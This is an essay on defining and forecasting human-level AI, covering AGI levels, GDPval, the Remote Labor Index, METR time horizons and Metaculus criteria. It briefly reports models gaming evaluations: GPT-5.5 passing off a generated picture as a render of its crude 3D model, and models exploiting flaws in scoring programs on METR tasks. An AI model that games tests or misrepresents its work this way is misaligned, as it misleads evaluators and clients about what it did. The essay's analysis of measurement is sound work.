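The grid helps translate between definitions. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, they were describing level 1. Morris and colleagues think many other definitions fit level 2, "Competent AGI", while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. Two people whose forecasts are 20 years apart may have different levels in mind.

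A general system reaches a level by performing at the percentile set for that level on most mental tasks, though it can do better on some and worse on others. Morris and colleagues deliberately don't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether any are compulsory. They suspect the share should be very high but below 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

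GPT-5's profile shows why forecasters need to settle this. If "most" means more than half of the Hendrycks domains, and half marks stand in for the required percentile, GPT-5 passes in five of the ten domains (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and hearing), one short of most. But McGrew's older list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If testers merged those two domains, GPT-5 would pass in five out of nine, which is most, and its average would rise from 57% to 61%. Merging two of its weak areas makes them count once instead of twice, which changes the weighting even if nobody intended to.

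This problem is worse with everyday tasks, which have no agreed boundaries. "Run a small business" could be one task or five hundred, and someone who lists every spreadsheet operation separately will find that machines can do most of the tasks. A forecast of Competent AGI therefore needs a finished list of tasks, with a rule for how finely to divide them and how much each one counts.

It also needs to state what share of the tasks a system must pass, because otherwise it is hard to show that a system falls short. Morris and colleagues say that testers can show this by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. That works if a system must pass every task. But if it may fail one task in twenty, a system with a hundred known failures could still qualify, as long as the list has at least 2,000 tasks.

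## Task categories taken from paid work and from the length of tasks

Forecasters can use an existing list of tasks instead of defining their own. The usual source for paid work is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks hundreds of occupations down into tasks. A nurse's tasks, for example, include recording vital signs and giving medication. O\*NET also rates how relevant, important and frequent each task is within its occupation, and forecasters can use these ratings as weights. They can also ignore occupations and sort tasks by how long they take people.

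### Rating tasks for exposure

Exposure studies use O\*NET to estimate how much of each job AI could affect. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three groups: those a model could speed up that much on its own, those it could speed up that much only with extra software built around it, and the rest.

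A job's exposure depends on how much the middle group counts. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks, with three in the first group, four in the middle group and three in the last. Its exposure is 30% if the middle group counts for nothing, 50% if it counts half, and 70% if it counts in full. Eloundou and colleagues calculated all three versions. They estimated that about 19% of American workers were in occupations where at least half the tasks were exposed.

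Such ratings are a poor guide to when machines will match people, though they were more useful for guessing which jobs would change. Drafting contracts counts as exposed if a model halves the time it takes a lawyer, even though the lawyer still does the task. The ratings were also based on judgments about what models could do rather than on test results, and they date from 2023, the year GPT-4 came out.

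### What a list of tasks leaves out

A machine that could do every task on the list might still be unable to do the job. Workers also decide what to do next, find out what a client really wants, and notice when one piece of work no longer fits the rest. A tester who sets tasks one at a time does these parts of the job for the machine.

The list also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. A machine could learn to do every task on a 2023 list while people moved on to work that isn't on it.

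Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, argue that people may not always be able to move to new jobs when machines take over their old ones. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people could learn other jobs and the calculators couldn't. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work, without having been trained narrowly on those tasks, would probably have general skills that it could apply to new jobs too. That seems right, but the condition about narrow training is important, because a high score on a fixed list of tasks is evidence of general skill only if the developer didn't prepare the system for that list.

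### GDPval

Testers can give tasks to a model and compare its results with a professional's, instead of rating the tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and real estate agents. They are the occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP, among those that consist mainly of computer work. An occupation met that last condition if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by the database's ratings, were digital.

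Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a product such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

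For the published results, other professionals in the same occupation compared products for 220 of these tasks without being told which came from a person. They could prefer one or call it a tie, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of the time and tying 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares three such tests.

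Parity on the win-or-tie rate is above 50% because ties count for both sides. If 14% of comparisons are ties, two equally good professionals would each win 43% and lose 43%, so each would win or tie 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly above that level. But it was compared with only one professional's attempt at each task, and two judges gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of professionals rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost, and they most often judged it acceptable but not as good. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a rating for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, this suggests a catastrophic result in roughly one task in 50. An employee with that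 record might lose the job, however good the rest of their work was.

GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Its prompts also include all the context the model needs. In one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is some evidence that the parts of a job left out of a task list are hard for models as well as hard to test.

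### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. Typical projects include a 3D model of a ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan with pictures of the redesigned rooms. They used Upwork's categories because they found that O\*NET's, which describe long-term occupations, suited freelance work less well. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

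Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly every project failed, and the researchers expect it to fall as the machines improve.

Manus, an AI agent made by the company Butterfly Effect, scored highest in the first round, in October 2025, with 2.5%. Many failures were basic. About 36% of products were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and 18% had corrupted files. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average. They were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the value, so weighting projects by price would have halved its score.

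Scores have risen quickly since then:

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (first round) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

The last three figures come from the leaderboard that Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, showed in October 2026. They correspond to 43, 50 and 51 of the 240 projects, so Opus 5.5 led Astra by one project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives no margin of error, but it would be about five percentage points either way for a random sample of this size.

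Better conditions account for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had only an hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by the time of Fable 5, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work before submission. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. These changes are reasonable, since a company that wanted the work done would make them too, but they mean the models themselves improved less than the table suggests.

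Evaluating the work is hard. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a bathroom. An image generator had produced the picture, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety had tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on earlier AI models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. Forecasts of Remote Labor Index scores should therefore specify human judges.

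### Why the two tests give such different results

GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results may seem to conflict, because both tests compare a machine's work with a professional's on tasks described as economically valuable.

The biggest difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the kind of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and usually produce an office document. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and architecture, because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result on a website. This rule excluded back-end programming, which models are good at. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' early successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts.

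The projects are also about four times as long on average, but length doesn't seem to explain much, because models do about as well on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones. Brand and Burnham suggest that multimedia work takes people a long time because it has many fiddly details. A 60-hour project to model and animate a pair of earbuds may take a person a long time without being intellectually harder than a legal memo.

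The tests also set different standards. A GDPval judge picks the better product, so a machine can win with mediocre work if the professional's was worse. A project in the Remote Labor Index must also be good enough for a client to accept. How a test credits partly finished work can matter just as much. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional work, the leading model passes 45.9% of tasks but averages a score of 77.4%, presumably because the average includes partial credit.

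The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-5 could often write a report as well as a professional and could hardly ever finish a multimedia project. Neither figure estimates the share of all computer work that machines can do, because nobody has drawn a random sample of that work. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored almost perfectly on these tests, they would not replace professionals, who would instead delegate work to them and check it, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

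### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, classifies tasks by length instead of occupation. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. It works as follows:

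1. METR collects tasks that take people anything from a few seconds to many hours. Most involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. People with the relevant skills attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no successful attempt to time, it estimates the length.
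3. The model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, doubling a task from five minutes to ten has the same effect as doubling it from five hours to ten.

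A horizon of 16 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two working days. The model may take much less than 16 hours to finish them.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
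| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The dates are release dates, except the one for Mythos Preview, which is the month METR evaluated it. The values up to Opus 4.5 predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The increase from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours is at least eight doublings, or at least one every four and a half months. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's next major estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, didn't produce a single usable number, for reasons given below.

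### From 50% to 95%

Few employers would want a worker who fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, although METR gives that figure only as a minimum, these two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so *b*(log₂ 16 − log₂ 3.1) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The difference between the logarithms is about 2.37 doublings, which makes *b* about 0.59. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by about 44%. The same formula then gives the horizon for any other success rate:

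| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last three rows extrapolate the fitted curve and aren't measurements. A different curve through the same 50% point would give different horizons. For instance, if a model had the same chance of failing in each minute of work, its 95% horizon would be about 71 minutes instead of 29. But that curve would also put the 80% horizon at more than five hours, well above METR's figure. Flaws in the tasks also matter more at high success rates. If one short task in twenty had a broken scoring program, no model could score above 95% on the short tasks without cheating.

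The required rate can move a forecast by years. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their longer timelines once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, but they don't specify how often the systems must succeed. Take two weeks, or 80 working hours, as the length. Starting from the values above in March 2026, and assuming that the curve keeps its shape, the dates would be:

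| Required success rate | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Around the end of 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| 80% | Autumn 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 95% | Late summer 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Raising the requirement from 50% to 95% delays the event by about 20 months at the faster pace and almost three years at the slower one.

### Choosing the required success rate

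The right success rate depends mainly on how easily someone can check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a professional who asks a machine to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the machine's working time, *R* is the time needed for review, *w* is the machine's success rate and *H* is the professional's working time. In their data, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 needed only about four and a half minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as a person. But it succeeded only 39% of the time, so *T* comes to about 360 minutes, and the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before.

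Using the machine saves time when *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, about 28% here. If the review took 20 minutes instead of 109, a success rate of just over 6% would be enough. Even a machine that never failed would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still reviewed all its work.

A 50% success rate is therefore enough for a useful assistant if its mistakes are easy to spot. If the system replaces the professional, nobody reviews its work and every failure reaches the client. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their calculation ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes. For a forecast about unsupervised work, a 95% success rate is probably too low in fields such as payroll or medicine, while 80% might be enough for a first draft of an advertisement.

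### Objections to time horizons

Most of METR's tasks involve software, where AI is unusually strong. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test built from open-source software projects, but 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale Labs. In July 2025, METR addressed this limitation by using other people's benchmarks to estimate horizons in other fields. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but horizons were growing at similar rates in most of the fields. Horizons for other kinds of work may therefore grow at a similar rate, even though their lengths differ.

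The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the results of the Remote Labor Index and found that success didn't fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. In METR's formula, this means that *b* is about zero or negative, so the point where the curve crosses 50% is either meaningless or doesn't exist. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. In GDPval, by contrast, win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

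Task length seems to be a reasonable measure of difficulty within one kind of work but a bad one across different kinds. A ten-hour programming project usually involves more decisions than a one-hour project, and so more chances to go wrong. There is no such reason to expect a ten-hour animation to be harder for a machine than a one-hour music transcription.

Long tasks are also scarce, because METR has to find and pay skilled people who can spend days on each one. Only a few dozen of its tasks take eight hours or more, so a few results can greatly change a strong model's estimated time horizon. METR added long tasks in January 2026 but says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. A forecast that will be resolved using METR's figures therefore shouldn't use a 100-hour threshold unless METR replaces the tasks.

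Another complaint is that the tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, and they require no negotiation with colleagues. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for messiness to test whether this matters. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the tidier ones. This is a fair reply about the trend, although even METR's messiest tasks were tidy compared with many jobs.

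METR usually times people who are new to the project, which also affects what "16 hours" means. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours could take an experienced employee an hour or two. For an employer, METR's horizons are therefore a comparison with a skilled new contractor, not with the person who already does the job.

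Cheating has become the hardest problem. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours under its strictest scoring of such attempts, 71 hours under another method, and more than 270 hours under its most lenient. The range covers more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. METR said none of the three figures was robust.

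For a forecast about paid work, it makes the most sense to count an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, since a client wouldn't pay for a fake result. This may understate what the model could have done if it had tried honestly. Excluding those attempts could inflate the model's time horizon, because it may cheat mostly on the tasks it can't do.

### Which makes the better forecast target?

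| | Categories of paid work | Length of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts best | Which kinds of work machines can do to a professional standard | When machines will handle longer projects of a kind they already do |
| Main advantage | The tasks resemble work that people pay for | The scale has no upper limit, so it gives a trend to extend |
| Fails when | The work depends on clients, colleagues or context that the test leaves out | Long tasks aren't harder than short ones |
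| Success rate | Part of the score, as the share of tasks passed | Someone has to choose it |
| Limit on measurement | Expert judges are slow and expensive | Few tasks are long enough for the best models |

Percentages are hard to extrapolate. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 21.3% in about a year. It will reach 50% in spring 2028 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, or about a year earlier if the odds of success keep growing by the same factor. One year of data isn't enough to tell which curve is right, and the improved test conditions add to the uncertainty. The time horizon is easier to extrapolate because it has a longer history and a steadier trend. Sarma and colleagues suggest that monitors could also follow it in real time, along with other indicators, to detect sudden jumps in ability.

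A steady trend isn't much help if it measures the wrong quantity. A forecaster who wants to know when studios will stop hiring animators would learn more from a jump in the relevant part of the Remote Labor Index than from another doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the more natural choice for forecasting an automated coder, because the work is software and the length of a task tracks its difficulty. The forecaster would still have to add a success rate and a rule about cheating.

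Neither kind of task category is a good target for forecasting full automation of labour (FAOL). GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks all leave out physical work, and the two tests of paid work also exclude most dealings with other people. A machine with perfect scores on all three could still be unable to do most of a nurse's job.

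## Writing criteria that can be settled

A forecaster who has chosen the tasks, the people and the test conditions still has to write rules that a stranger can apply years later. Most questions about human-level machines use one of three kinds of rule: a list of tests that a machine must pass, a vote by judges, or an effect that anyone can observe, such as a company's profits. Any of these rules can fail by leaving the question open long after machines have the ability its author cared about, or by resolving it as "yes" for a machine that doesn't have that ability.

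### Metaculus's lists of tests

With a list of criteria, anyone with access to the machine can check the answer, and forecasters can consider each item separately. The best-known lists are in two Metaculus questions, which ask when the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI systems will arrive. In October 2026, both questions were still open, with median forecasts of September 2027 and November 2030.

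The weakly general question dates from January 2020. A single system has to do four things, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

| Requirement | Has any system met it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Disputed. GPT-4.5 has the best-known claim |
| Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test | Probably, but not GPT-3, which often gets the credit |
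| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Nearly, by GPT-4 in 2023. Newer models could almost certainly do it |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a tally that Ethan Mollick shared in March 2026, in which GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 have met the first three items and only the game remains. The tally is too generous, because GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators in five-minute conversations that were mostly small talk, whereas Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner item as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. That item also depends on the standards of a defunct contest, which last ran in 2019 and never awarded the silver medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner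 Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as "ambiguous".

A Winograd test asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide." Here "it" refers to the sofa, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" refers to the door. On Winogrande, the version that Metaculus suggests, OpenAI reported about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, so neither reached 90%. Later models would very probably reach it, but the test is now so easy for them that companies have little reason to run it.

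The tally also describes the SAT item as about 75% accuracy, when the requirement is to do as well as the 75th percentile of students. GPT-4 scored higher, around the 89th percentile, though OpenAI gave it most of the exam as text instead of page images. The SAT has since changed format, but the criteria specify exams from about 2015 to 2020, so anyone can still run the test.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learning programs because the player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. The 100-hour limit makes it harder, because at 60 frames per second the program gets only 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the 200 million researchers have usually allowed programs learning Atari games.

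The criteria for the general system are harder, and Metaculus describes them only as "completable by at least some humans":

| Requirement | Has any system met it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration. In the published tests that models have passed, games lasted 15 minutes at most |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
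| Average at least 90% on a question set covering 57 subjects, now called MMLU | Yes. OpenAI reported 92.3% for its o1 model in 2024 |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 programming benchmark, with one answer each | Unclear, because companies rarely report APPS scores for new models |

### How the lists have changed

Both lists have changed since people began forecasting on them. An older version of the weakly general question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the same four tests, but its title suggests full AGI. It also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a repost filed under March 2023, has the new title but still includes that limit, which Metaculus later dropped. Dropping it was sensible because nobody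 outside an AI company can count the exams in its training data, but people who forecast before and after the change were forecasting slightly different events.

The copy of the harder question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires only a 90% average across the 57 subjects. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that is supposed to use the same criteria as Metaculus, also requires at least 75% in every subject. A model that averaged 93% but got 70% in one subject would satisfy the first version and fail the second. If the answer key for a single subject had enough mistakes, even a model that answered every question correctly could score below 75% in that subject and fail the second version.

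Authors sometimes have to correct their criteria, but they should publish the date and the old wording with each change. If the change could alter the outcome, it is better to open a new question and leave the old one as it was.

### Why a question stays open after most of its tests have fallen

Even by a generous count, only three of the four tests for "weakly general" AI have been passed, by three different models. Metaculus requires one "unified" system, integrated enough that it could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in a video game. Nobody has publicly put a single system through all four tests. AI companies gain little from beating a video game from 1984, and no one else, including Metaculus, has taken on the testing.

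A company could also settle the question by making a "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria. A general announcement about AGI isn't enough. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this model", but he did not claim that Astra met specific criteria such as exploring 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

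Some people would rather settle such questions by the intent of the criteria than by their wording. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an early OpenAI agent that operates a computer, argues that the agent already satisfied the original intention of the game requirement, based on how it played a simplified game with similar logic. The agent worked out most of the rules but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was climbing, and it won only after the author explained the problem. The criteria require the system to learn from visual input, so this failure matters even though poor eyesight may seem a trivial reason to fail a test of general ability. Waiving a requirement afterwards would also be unfair to people who bet on the wording. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of the game and the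 requirement for a unified system. If a judge had waived either one, that trader would have lost despite reading the rules correctly.

The author could have avoided most of this by opening a separate question for each test as well as one for the whole list. Each separate question would have resolved when a system passed its test, giving forecasters a record of their accuracy. The author could also have named someone to run the tests every year on the best available system.

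### When a named benchmark breaks

SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can become unreliable before any model passes it. It contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a program marks each answer by running checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder and Epoch AI, at least 59.4% of those problems had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

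Suppose someone had asked in 2024 whether a system would score 90% on the benchmark by the end of 2026. About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are faulty. If their checks rejected every correct solution that didn't happen to match the expected one, an excellent programmer might score only about 84%. A system could still reach 90% by remembering solutions from its training data, so memorization rather than programming skill could settle the question.

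Removing the faulty problems could reverse the outcome. A system that solved 400 of the 418 sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 80% on the original benchmark and 96% on the corrected one. However, OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed them, so the audit provides little evidence about the other 362. Some of those could have the opposite fault and accept wrong solutions.

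A fallback clause specifies what happens if part of the question stops working. These four would have helped:

- If an independent audit finds faulty problems, the score will be recalculated without them.
- If a developer can't show that its system was trained without the problems, only problems published after training ended will count.
- If the publisher or two named evaluators withdraw the benchmark, a named replacement will take over, with a new threshold based on how well people do on it.
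- If the replacement fails too, the question will be annulled.

The last clause is needed because a fallback that said only "use SWE-bench Pro" would have needed its own fallback. SWE-bench Pro was the obvious replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI audited Pro as well in 2026, and Scale Labs now reports scores on a second version. The replacement also needs its own threshold, because 90% on one benchmark may be much harder to reach than 90% on another.

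Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, generate them during the test, or keep them under strict access controls. Leaked answers are less likely to invalidate a forecasting question based on such a test. But if the new problems get harder over time, the same percentage score becomes harder to reach, so people have to take each new set as well.

### Votes by judges

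A vote by judges is attractive for a broad idea such as AGI because judges can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when the question was written. They can also notice that a machine has passed a test by cheating, or that one trivial requirement is delaying the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast depends on whether most of its expert panel agrees that AGI exists. Its standard is the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is demanding enough that it should stop panellists from voting "yes" merely because a chatbot impressed them. But no panellist could check every occupation, so each will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

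Suppose the machine succeeds in every occupation tested, and five panellists will vote "yes" once tests have covered 80%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100% of these occupations respectively. A majority will vote "yes" at 95%. If the least strict panellist is replaced by someone who insists on 100%, there will be no majority until 99%. Testing the extra occupations could take years, so replacing one panellist could delay the verdict that long for the same machine.

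A larger panel reduces only the errors that panellists make independently. If each panellist independently judged the evidence correctly 70% of the time, the majority would be right 78% of the time on a panel of three and about 95% of the time on a panel of 15. Adding panellists who misread the definition in the same way would not correct the error.

If people dispute whether a system meets Metaculus's weakly general criteria, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. This is much easier than deciding whether AGI exists, because the voters only have to apply a list. The Manifold market on weak AGI required agreement by "industry experts" without naming any or saying how many had to agree. One trader refused to accept the rule on the grounds that industry experts are biased.

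Judges with money at stake are even worse. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified such a claim. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it, so it made sense to have outsiders decide.

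The clause lasted less than a year before the two companies revised their agreement again. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. A question about whether the panel would verify AGI by 2030 would then have concerned a panel with nothing left to decide. A question that relies on someone else's judges needs a rule for what happens if they disband, and in most cases annulling the question is fairer than resolving it "no".

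### Observable effects

An earlier agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI instead defined AGI by an economic effect, a profit threshold of $100 billion, according to a December 2024 TechCrunch report cited in METR's *AGI*. Accountants can check profits, and there are no test answers for a company to train a model on. The definition also avoids any argument about what intelligence is.

Profit is only loosely related to what a machine can do. Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in profit in 2022 by selling oil. An AI company could make as much from advertising or a very good coding tool, while a company with a far more capable system might make no profit because it spent all its revenue on new data centres. The threshold probably suited the contract better than it would suit a forecast of machine ability, because investors care about profit whatever its source.

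The criteria for a question about profits should also specify whether the threshold applies to one year or to all years together, whether it means profit before or after tax, and which published accounts will be used to settle the question. They should correct for inflation too. At 3% annual inflation, $100 billion in 2035 would buy what $70 billion bought in 2023.

Statistical offices keep revising their estimates of economic growth for years, so the criteria for a question about growth have to name a particular release, such as the first full-year estimate.

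### A worked question

"AI will reason better than people by 2030" has almost none of the details it needs. Even the date is unclear, since "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. A version that someone could settle might read:

**Will any AI system meet the following conditions in a test held between October and December 2030?**

| Part | Draft criteria |
|---|---|
| Problem class | 360 new, unpublished problems: 120 in scheduling, 120 in deduction from stated facts and 120 in finding the cause of a fault. Each type is divided equally among three lengths: 10 to 30, 31 to 80 and 81 to 200 steps. A program can check every answer. |
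| Comparator | 200 graduates with at least five years' experience in engineering, law, medicine or logistics. Each attempts 30 problems, ten of each length, and receives hourly pay plus a bonus for every correct answer. |
| Conditions | One hour and one final answer per problem. People have paper and a calculator. The system has a calculator and its developer's ordinary memory settings, but no internet access, no ability to run code and no software written for the test. Testers report its cost. |
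| Success rate | For each length, the system solves at least 80% of the problems and at least as large a share as the 20 highest-scoring people average. Every problem has five wordings, one with an irrelevant detail. People see one wording at random. The system attempts all five, and only its worst-scoring wording counts. |
| Judge | A named testing organisation that receives no money from AI developers runs the test and publishes every score. Three named people settle disputes about the rules by majority vote. |
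| Fallback | The judges remove any faulty problem from everyone's scores. If they remove more than 36, or if problems leak, the organisation repeats the test with new ones by March 2031. If it can't run the test, a named second organisation takes over. |
| Date | The organisation publishes the results by 30 June 2031. If there is no valid test by then, the question is annulled. |

The three problem types cover deduction and the search for a likely explanation, but not other kinds of reasoning, such as research mathematics and everyday social judgments. The question's title should mention the three types so that nobody quotes the result as a forecast about reasoning in general.

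Graduates with relevant experience are a more demanding comparison group than the median adult, who would be a more natural reading of "people". The criterion uses graduates because current systems might already beat the median adult at these problems, and a forecast that everyone puts at 99% isn't very informative. People will probably solve nearly all the short problems, so the system has to match their best scores on those. They may do badly on the long ones, and beating people who solve 30% of the problems would not show that a system was reliable, so the success rate also has an 80% minimum.

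Luck inflates the top human scores, which sets the bar slightly too high. Suppose the graduates' true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With only 30 problems each, chance adds a standard deviation of about 9 points. The 20 highest scores would average about 86%, while the 20 most able people would average about 81% over a very long test. Giving each person more problems would reduce the difference but cost more.

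Cost could easily prevent the test. Two hundred people working for up to 30 hours each at $60 an hour would cost as much as $360,000, before bonuses and the cost of writing the problems. The author should find the money before opening the question, or it may end up like the Loebner item, which was clear enough but had nobody to run it. Because this question has a yes-or-no answer, one test at the end of 2030 is enough. A question asking for the year machines first succeeded would need new problems and new human scores every year.

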